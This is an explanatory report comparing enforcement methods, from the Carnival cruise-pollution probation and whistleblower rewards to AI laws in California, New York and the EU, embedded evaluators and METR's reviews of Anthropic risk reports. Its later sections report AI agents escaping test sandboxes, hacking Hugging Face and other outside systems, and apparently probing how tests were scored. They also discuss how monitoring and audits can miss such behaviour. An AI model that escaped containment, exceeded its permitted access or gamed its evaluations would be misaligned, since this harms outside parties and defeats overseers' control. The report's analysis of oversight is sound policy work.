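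Princess pleaded guilty in December 2016, and in April 2017 Seitz imposed a penalty of $40 million, the largest ever for deliberate pollution from ships. The engineer received $1 million, or 2.5 percent of it. Seitz's breakdown of the penalty partly explains why the share was so far below half.

| Part of the penalty | Amount |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy (one count) | $27 million |
| False or missing records under APPS (four counts) | $2 million |
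| Obstruction of justice (two counts) | $1 million |
| Community service payment | $10 million |

The reward provision is part of APPS, and only four of the seven counts fell under that law. Half of the $2 million for those counts is $1 million, so the engineer probably received the maximum. An informant's maximum reward therefore depends heavily on how prosecutors divide the charges, which a sailor can't know when deciding whether to come forward.

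### Preparing ships for the court's auditors

Seitz also put Princess on probation for five years. Carnival had to follow a new compliance plan on every ship that could operate in US waters, which meant 75 ships by April 2018. An outside firm audited the ships, while the monitor reviewed the company as a whole and reported to the court.

Carnival paid for both the monitor and the auditors. According to the U.S. *Government's Final Status Report* (2022), the company also proposed the three candidates for monitor, then tried to restrict the number of ship visits, the budget and the scope of the work. It asked to see audits in advance and argued that security rules made unannounced audits impossible. The prosecutors and the court had to step in to protect the auditors' independence.

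From June 2017, Carnival secretly sent staff to ships about a week before their audits to find and correct problems. As far as the monitor could establish, the staff left no reports. The visits came to light that year, and on 4 December the company promised the judge that it would stop them. It later admitted that it had begun a second secret programme around 9 December, which lasted until March 2018. Travel Weekly's *Details emerge in Carnival Corp.'s environmental-compliance case* reports that the new visits no longer took place immediately before the audits. Even the manager responsible for the compliance plan did not know about them.

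In June 2019, Carnival admitted six violations of probation, two of which concerned these visits, and paid another $20 million. According to court documents cited in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty*, one purpose of the visits was to avoid adverse findings.

Regulators normally want companies to find and fix faults, and the ships were presumably in better condition afterwards, but the court was supposed to learn about the whole fleet from the audits. The auditors carried out about 31 ship audits a year, so an average ship could expect one roughly every two and a half years. If Carnival mainly improved the ships that were due for an audit next, the results were a poor guide to the others. Because the teams also kept their findings from the auditors, nobody outside the company could check whether other ships had the same faults.

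This is unusually strong evidence against announcing audits. Carnival was a repeat offender on probation, and after the first programme it knew that the judge disapproved. If it still prepared its ships in secret, firms with less to lose would probably do the same.

The settlement added 15 audits a year, which shortened the average gap between audits of the same ship to about 20 months. But the company could still prepare a ship if it knew which one came next. The auditors could have picked a ship at random a day or two before each audit. Cruise ships follow published timetables, so they are easy to find, and the company could have cleared the auditors in advance to board any ship in the fleet.

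The audits were still useful. Over five years, the auditors visited ships 151 times and offices and other sites on land 31 times, and recorded 1,011 findings. Some problems, such as ships throwing plastic overboard with their food waste, were too widespread to clean up in a week. Carnival's engineers had raised this issue, but the company acted only after the auditors looked inside the waste tanks.

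The monitor also depended on insiders. According to the 2018 report, the monitor learned of significant concerns only because employees shared them in confidence. The report's description of the first secret visits also draws on interviews with employees.

Seitz doubted that the fines had much effect by themselves. Carnival earned $3 billion to $4 billion a year before the pandemic, so $20 million was about two days' profit. She writes that the company's leaders became personally involved only after she threatened to close all US ports to its ships. She also made the chairman and chief executive attend the hearings, let employees listen in by phone and published the monitor's reports. Progress was still slow. In January 2022, three months before probation ended, Carnival admitted that it had failed to set up an independent team for internal investigations and paid another $1 million.

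### How many cases start with the crew

Crew members have helped in most successful US prosecutions of this kind. Pollock Cohen, a law firm, reports that whistleblowers were involved in 76 percent of successful APPS cases between 1993 and 2017. Courts could award them up to 50 percent of the fines and gave 28.8 percent on average. Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012) cites a lower figure from the Department of Justice, that whistleblower reports led to over 50 percent of prosecutions involving oily water separators.

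Both figures may be right, because they cover different periods and a whistleblower can be "involved" in a case that began with an inspector's suspicion. At least half of the cases probably started with the crew. Neither figure measures how many ships dump oil without anyone reporting it, or how many informants would have come forward without a reward. The engineer on the Caribbean Princess went to the British authorities first, which suggests that the American reward was not his main motive.

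The Associated Press (2024) reported that two companies had agreed to pay $2 million over the PS Dream, a tanker whose crew pumped oily waste into the Atlantic on the way to New Orleans. The evidence included video, as well as information from two whistleblowers on board.

In September 2026, Schuler reported that the manager and the owner of the container ship MSC Samira III had been fined a combined $1.75 million and put on probation for four years. For about seven months, until January 2025, engineers had bypassed the separator or made its monitor give false readings, and the crew then showed the Coast Guard a false record book in Philadelphia. Schuler mentions no informant, but because all the counts against the companies fell under APPS, one could have received up to $875,000. The Princess engineer received only slightly more, from a penalty 23 times as large.

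In November 2026, a US official confirmed that the Coast Guard had opened a criminal investigation into a possible magic pipe on the cruise ship MSC Poesia, which it had detained in Miami. Prosecutors had not charged anyone when The Maritime Executive reported this.

### Objections to the rewards

Even with a reward, sailors who report their officers risk their jobs and may have to keep living aboard with the people they accused. The Court Appointed Monitor (2022) found that many Carnival employees were still reluctant to speak up after five years of supervision, often because they feared retaliation, and that some felt pressure to hide problems.

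The Department of Justice argued in a court brief, quoted in slides published by the Environmental Law Institute, that the reward compensates crew members for the risk and may encourage others to come forward. But the money comes late, if at all. The Princess engineer had resigned by the time the case began, and waited more than three years for the award. Confidentiality may do more for people who want to keep their jobs. The monitor said that publishing its reports without naming sources helped employees trust that their concerns were reaching the court. Use of the company's hotline and other internal channels also increased.

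Rewards may also delay reports. Maritime Professional complained in 2012 that some whistleblowers gathered information for months and waited for a US port call instead of telling the company's designated person ashore, who could have dealt with the problem promptly. The ship may keep dumping in the meantime, and the informant may gain if more false entries lead to a larger fine.

This is a drawback, but the law causes part of the delay, because prosecutors need the ship to bring its false record into a US port. Reporting internally doesn't always work either, as the Princess engineer discovered. Courts could reduce the problem by giving smaller awards to people who wait without good reason. The law already allows this, because it sets only a maximum award.

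A reward of up to a million dollars might also tempt someone to stage evidence, for example by fitting a pipe that nobody had used and photographing it. But a photograph alone shouldn't be enough to convict anyone, because after a tip the Coast Guard examines the piping, studies the record book and interviews the crew. The informant gets nothing without a conviction. In all four convictions described here, the companies pleaded guilty, so staged evidence is an unlikely explanation for them, although an innocent company might occasionally plead guilty to avoid a long trial.

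A more serious limitation is that the system reaches only ships that call at US ports. One of Carnival's cruise lines stopped sending ships there during the probation period, which released it from the court's supervision. Seitz reports that a follow-up survey of employees found a better compliance culture in the lines still under supervision and an apparent decline in the one that had left.

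## What AI developers must report under California, New York and EU law

Frontier AI developers do much of their riskiest work where inspectors cannot see it. A developer may train and test a model for months before anyone outside the company can use it, and it keeps the records of what went wrong on its own computers. California, New York and the European Union have responded mainly by requiring developers to report on themselves.

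California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission could start fining them a year later. An EU Code of Practice explains how developers of the most powerful models can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so.

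| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main documents | Safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework, transparency reports | Technical documentation; under the Code, also a safety framework and a report on each model |
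| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Who may check | Office of Emergency Services reads reports; Attorney General can investigate and sue | New office in the financial regulator; Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
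| Protection for staff who report | Mainly safety staff | None in the Act | EU whistleblower directive |

### The duties in each place

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties and all fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

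New York originally planned stricter rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final version adopts California's revenue threshold and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* adds that legislators dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections, so whistleblowers will have to rely on the state's general labour law.

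New York is stricter than California in two ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. That office could later ask for more detail without a new law.

The EU's strictest duties start at a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code sets the reporting deadline at two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

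### Calendar dates, events and demands

Some of these duties recur at regular intervals. In California, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. Every three months, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. The developer can propose another reasonable schedule for these summaries.

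A predictable date does less harm here than in a factory inspection, because the state doesn't measure anything on that date. The weakness is that the developer decides what to assess and how to summarise it. The summaries may also come too late. A company could start using a dangerous model in early January, replace it in March and not tell the state about the risk until the end of that month.

Events trigger the other duties. A developer must publish its report on a new model by the time it releases the model to others, so a model that stays inside the company needs no public report, even if thousands of employees use it. The developer must also explain any material change to its framework within 30 days.

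SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. The law doesn't define discovery, so a company with poor monitoring may have more time to report than one that watches its models closely. California could start the 15 days when any employee has good reason to suspect an incident, as EPA's audit policy does for violations.

The EU also lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer at any time. If these aren't enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, who may get access to the source code. Refusing access or supplying misleading information can lead to the same maximum fine as breaking the underlying rules. Of the powers in the three jurisdictions, these come closest to random inspection, but they deter violations only if developers expect the Commission to use them.

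California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers send, but doesn't let it enter a company, examine its records or test a model. A developer that removes trade secrets from a published document must keep the full version for five years. This keeps the evidence available for investigations, but SB 53 gives nobody a routine right to read it. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas in an investigation, but usually needs a reason to investigate.

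### What a false report could cost

SB 53's largest fine for one violation is $1 million. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes, based on the revenue Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

Revenue is only a rough guide, because deterrence depends on what the company gains from the violation. Suppose a developer could bring forward a release by leaving a bad test result out of its report, and that the earlier release would earn it an extra $10 million. The deterrence condition then gives the lowest chance of detection at which the fine would cancel out this gain:

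| Rule | Largest fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Impossible |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | Impossible |
| New York before the amendment, later violation | $30 million | 33% |
| EU, for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue | $1.5 billion | 0.7% |

In California, even a developer certain to be caught would come out $9 million ahead. The Attorney General might charge several violations at once, such as a false statement and a failure to follow the framework, but it would take ten maximum fines to match the gain. An analysis by the California Legislature lists a late amendment that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A single $10 million fine would have matched the gain in this example, but only if detection were certain.

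The EU figure is a maximum, and the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate, so the real threshold would be higher than 0.7 percent. Developers everywhere also risk losing customers and being sued under other laws, but, as with fines, only if someone discovers the violation. For a company that sells to banks and governments, the publicity could easily cost more than $1 million.

Nobody has estimated how likely that is. Outsiders can sometimes compare a developer's published promises with what it does. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) describes an early example. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI denied. Outsiders can't check the confidential summaries this way, or an incident that the company never mentions. Air regulators could use satellites to check what a power plant reported, but satellites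 can't show what happens inside a company's computer network. Evidence of a violation there is most likely to come from an employee, as with oil dumped at sea.

### Who is protected for speaking up

California's SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing "covered" employees who report certain dangers or violations to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who files one monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

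However, California's AI whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Engineers who work on something else can still use the state's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects people who report suspected violations, so they may have no protection if they report a serious danger that breaks no rule.

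In the example of the ship's crew, ten people each had a 5 percent chance of reporting, so the chance of at least one report was 40 percent. If ten employees know of a danger at an AI company but the law protects only three of them, and those three each have a 5 percent chance of reporting it while the other seven each have a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one report falls to 20 percent.

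The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors as well as employees, but it applies only to breaches of the law, so it has a similar gap for dangers that are legal. Unlike the US law on ship pollution, SB 53 doesn't offer whistleblowers a share of the fine. Its maximum fine is $1 million, and half of that would be a modest reward for someone who might lose a highly paid job and valuable shares.

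### The attack on Hugging Face

SB 53 faced its first big test in July 2026. While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, a large group of its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that they were its own. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days. It also recounts OpenAI's explanation that the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face contacted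 it days later.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but SB 53 apparently did not require a report. Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the attack below the law's reporting threshold.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model and loss of control over one, count only if someone dies or is injured. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality. The attack fits none of these three. The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that, outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

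KQED reads this exception as covering OpenAI's test. That isn't obvious, because the exception is for tests meant to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. Whether OpenAI had to report depends on whether the agents deceived it and how much danger this revealed. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office of state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan also considers the duty to report unclear. A developer with 15 days to decide whether to file would have had good arguments for not reporting.

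New York's 72-hour deadline would make little difference if an incident fell outside the definition of a reportable incident. The EU's Code names cyberattacks among the breaches that developers must report within five days, so OpenAI would have had a weaker case for not reporting the attack. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and at least one of the models in the attack was unreleased.

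The public learned more from investigations that SB 53 does not require. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. A coalition of attorneys general from 15 states also pressed OpenAI for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

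California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The complaint's first page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

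According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the California Attorney General that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

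Most of the 79 incidents probably fell outside the legal definition, and many may have been harmless, so the figure does not show that OpenAI hid 79 incidents it should have reported. It does suggest that a regulator that relies on mandatory incident reports will miss most of the events it would want to study.

The lawsuit may also affect what other developers disclose. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Other developers may have had no such incidents, or may not have disclosed them. If only companies that admit incidents are sued, developers will have more reason to stay silent. California's complaint partly guards against this because it criticizes OpenAI for withholding information as well as for the attack.

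### The case for transparency first

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on the motto "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, is a guide to putting it into practice. It argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may lock in methods that don't work, but that waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure lets developers, who have most of the expertise, choose their own precautions while the government collects evidence for later rules.

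This is a reasonable argument for a young technology. A legislator who tried to specify the right safety tests in 2024 would probably have chosen ones that were useless two years later. Publication also turns voluntary promises into legal duties, because a large developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement about it. The cost is low, which matters if strict rules would favour the companies that can afford the most lawyers.

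But a developer can weaken the framework it has to follow, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, which makes the duty to follow it a weaker deterrent. KQED cites a recent assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

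Critics mainly object that the state can't check the reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on the media, tips from insiders and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group wrote this eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, and later events largely support its argument. The first report came from the victim, and the state learned about other incidents only after it began an investigation.

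Singer and colleagues see the law as a first step. They recommend that California build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also discuss which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. In making the first two recommendations, they concede much of the critics' case, since SB 53 as written relies more on trust than on verification.

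Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Their inside knowledge of the field gives their practical advice some weight, but the report is not the best source for the case against relying on developers.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wanted a tougher version of the law, which it had once opposed. In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The lower threshold alone would not have covered the attack, which injured nobody, but the bill would also require developers to disclose such incidents and would let a state agency shut down models in an emergency.

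The state's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027. It will combine the reports and remove the companies' names, so readers won't be able to tell which developers reported nothing. The state won't know whether those developers had no incidents, missed them or hid them, unless someone with access to their internal records can check.

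## Auditors stationed inside AI companies

An official who reads a developer's incident reports can't tell what is missing from them, but someone who works inside the company might. Some regulators station resident inspectors permanently at the sites they inspect, so firms can't clean up before an inspector arrives. In 2026, researchers, legislators and one AI developer proposed similar arrangements for frontier AI.

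In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that independent auditors check developers' safety claims against their confidential records. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework under which an outside evaluator would review each developer's risk reports. In the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive went further and outlined a law that would put "embedded evaluators" inside the companies (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In December, California legislators introduced two bills with related aims, AB 1 and SB 27.

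| Proposal | What an outsider would see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Unredacted risk reports, the most capable models, answers to questions | Regularly, with a new risk report at least every six months |
| Brundage and colleagues | Depending on the audit: the inside of models, training processes, use of computing power, governance records, interviews with staff | At intervals, after major changes, and continuously for whatever changes fast |
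| Amodei, autumn | Roughly what an employee sees, including how the company trains its models | Continuously |
| AB 1 | The work of large developers, from development to release | Continuously, through evaluators whom the state assigns |
| SB 27 | How a developer divides its computing power between research, reducing risks and serving customers | Monthly |

### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" could mean reading a company's own summary or searching its computers for months. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which show how much a conclusion depends on trusting what the company says.

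AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of one AI system, in which the auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company.

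Auditors at AAL-3 take still less for granted. At AAL-4, they check continuously and can be sure the company has not deceived them about anything important. According to Brundage and colleagues, neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

By this scale, no audit available today could rule out a developer cheating as Volkswagen did. Lower-level audits may still catch a dishonest company. Carnival's auditors recorded more than a thousand findings even though the company had secretly prepared some ships for them. But a clean report at AAL-1 or AAL-2 is good evidence of safety only if the company has been honest.

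Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, and these organisations would benefit from more demand for audits. Their statement that the highest levels are out of reach is more credible because it limits what their organisations can sell.

Brundage and colleagues also propose checking more often whatever changes more quickly. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture in depth at intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated tools would continuously monitor what can change overnight, such as how a model responds to customers' software.

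This fits what the inspection models imply about hiding. A company can't acquire a careful safety culture in the week before an audit, so knowing the date in advance does little harm to an audit of culture. But the company could tighten a filter against dangerous requests while the auditors are testing it, then loosen it when they leave. To detect this, the auditors would have to keep sending test requests at times the company can't predict.

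Reviews after major events have a different weakness, because they depend on the auditor finding out about the event. Everyone can see a public release, but only insiders know when a company starts using a new model internally or loses control of one in a test.

The paper also proposes that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model is safe to test because it has no internet access. If an engineer connects it to the internet the next day, the conclusion should lapse at once, even if the next full audit is months away.

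### Access like an employee's

Amodei first proposed embedded evaluators in September. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the plan, which would have each company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether models behave as their developers intend. It would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.

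In November, Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The others are compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and government power over the pace of development. One such speed limit would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A regulator could hardly enforce this from outside, because only people with access to the company's systems can see which model is doing the research.

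Anthropic's June framework would have given outsiders much less access. An evaluator would receive the full risk reports and the system cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results, and could use the models and ask questions. But most of this material is the company's own account. An embedded evaluator can look up the records behind a claim and may notice problems missing from the reports.

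Anthropic has begun to try this with a team from METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that the team had started to receive employee-like access. 春夏冬 (2026) reported for a Japanese news site, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk staff. They also have company computers and office space.

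Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they can abandon a pledge more easily than a legal duty.

### The California bills

AB 1 would create such a duty. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's official summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill's strictest rules would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The state would assign embedded evaluators to these companies, so a developer could not choose a lenient one, which plants in Gujarat could do under the old audit system.

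Developers would also have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally, not just before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were in imminent danger. Under SB 53, the current law, the limits are 15 days and 24 hours. An evaluator on site would make the deadlines easier to enforce, because it would be harder for a company to claim that it discovered an incident later than it did.

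SB 27 would require developers to publish how they divide their computing power every month, subject to independent verification, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. The Office of Emergency Services could then limit the share that goes to frontier research or require a minimum share for reducing risks.

California laws signed in September set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires third-party safety audits.

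California legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27 on 7 December, and neither is law. The state's Attorney General sponsors both bills. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White (*California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bills, Mowshowitz (2026) expects AB 1 to pass in a similar form once legislators have fixed its technical problems. Congress could still override it. A bipartisan draft of a federal law would block state rules on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it.

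### What METR found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) set out the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including one it used only internally. One part deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section in October. The reviewers worked before METR received employee-like access and relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

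Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. That reason will weaken as models improve. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. In the factory example, the fine had to double if inspectors missed half of the traces. Nobody knows what fraction of dangerous behaviour in AI models current methods miss, so a regulator could not calculate how large the fine should be.

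The internal report was still more informative than the public one because it contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led METR to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had more access for its next reviews, published on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on extensive internal data as well as the private report. The review concerns the danger that AI could take over research and speed it up beyond human control. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold should give a company time to prepare, so a disagreement about it matters even when the immediate danger is small.

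METR had challenged the company's reasoning before. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

The greater access in November came with more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster.

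METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the redactions affected important findings. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

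### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it extended the program to every operating plant, usually with at least two inspectors at each. The inspectors are federal employees, and the agency moves them after at most seven years at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff.

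Resident inspectors walk through the plant, watch operators in the control room and read the logs. They also check how the company handles faults its workers report. They can't examine everything, so they choose a sample. They work some nights and weekends. Specialists from the agency's regional offices visit to inspect matters that need their expertise.

Federal rules require the plant's owner to give inspectors a free office and the same immediate access as regular employees. The owner must also make sure that staff don't tell others at the plant that an inspector is present. Resident inspectors are on site all the time, but workers should not know when one is about to walk in. The rule is meant to prevent tip-offs like those at Upper Big Branch.

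Despite all this, the inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio missed one of the most dangerous faults ever found at a US reactor. In March 2002, workers repairing the plant during a shutdown discovered a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the boric acid in it had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, less than a centimetre thick and not designed for the purpose, still held back the water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

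The corrosion had probably gone on for at least four years. Inspectors could not see the lid while the reactor was running, and the plant shut down to refuel only about every two years. Even then, deposits of boric acid covered part of the metal. But the leak left signs elsewhere. Rust particles clogged the filters of the plant's radiation monitors, and workers repeatedly had to clean boric acid off the air coolers.

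NRC inspectors knew of some of these signs but did not recognise what they meant together. GAO concluded in 2004 that the agency had inspected Davis-Besse less and asked fewer questions because it considered the plant a good performer. The plant's record was good partly because inspectors had missed problems there.

In 2001, after cracks appeared at other reactors, the NRC asked plants how thoroughly they had inspected their nozzles. Davis-Besse's operator gave false answers, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's Inspector General found that the agency had agreed to this compromise largely to limit the company's costs.

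Resident inspectors may have prevented many other failures, so this one does not show that they are useless. Researchers can't compare plants with and without them, because every US plant has them. In this case, the inspectors could not see the damaged part, they did not connect the signs they could see, and their superiors hesitated to stop a profitable plant on incomplete evidence. All three problems could occur at an AI company, where six evaluators would have to choose which of many thousands of tests and conversations to look into.

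### Few firms and digital records

In some ways, an AI developer is easier to watch than a polluter. Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants, so stationing a team of six at each would take 120,000 people. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, a team of six costs $3 million a year, which Anthropic earned in less than half an hour in the third quarter of 2026. Ten such teams would cost $30 million a year.

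AI developers also keep digital records of much of what their models do. A transcript of everything a model wrote or did during a test can be stored for years, whereas smoke disappears within hours. If the records are complete, evaluators can still find a January violation in August, so the company gains nothing from knowing when they will look.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. After searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, the company announced in July that its Claude models had broken into outside systems three times. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its search had missed. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January.

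Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, which would take a person reading one a minute about 4,000 working years. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Drawing transcripts at random would not have helped much. If each of the four incidents had been recorded in a single transcript, a random sample of one million would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of them. Random samples work better for more common violations. If a model broke a rule in one transcript out of 10,000, a sample of 30,000 would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one case. Evaluators looking for rare disasters need to search all the records, so they depend on tools that can recognise one.

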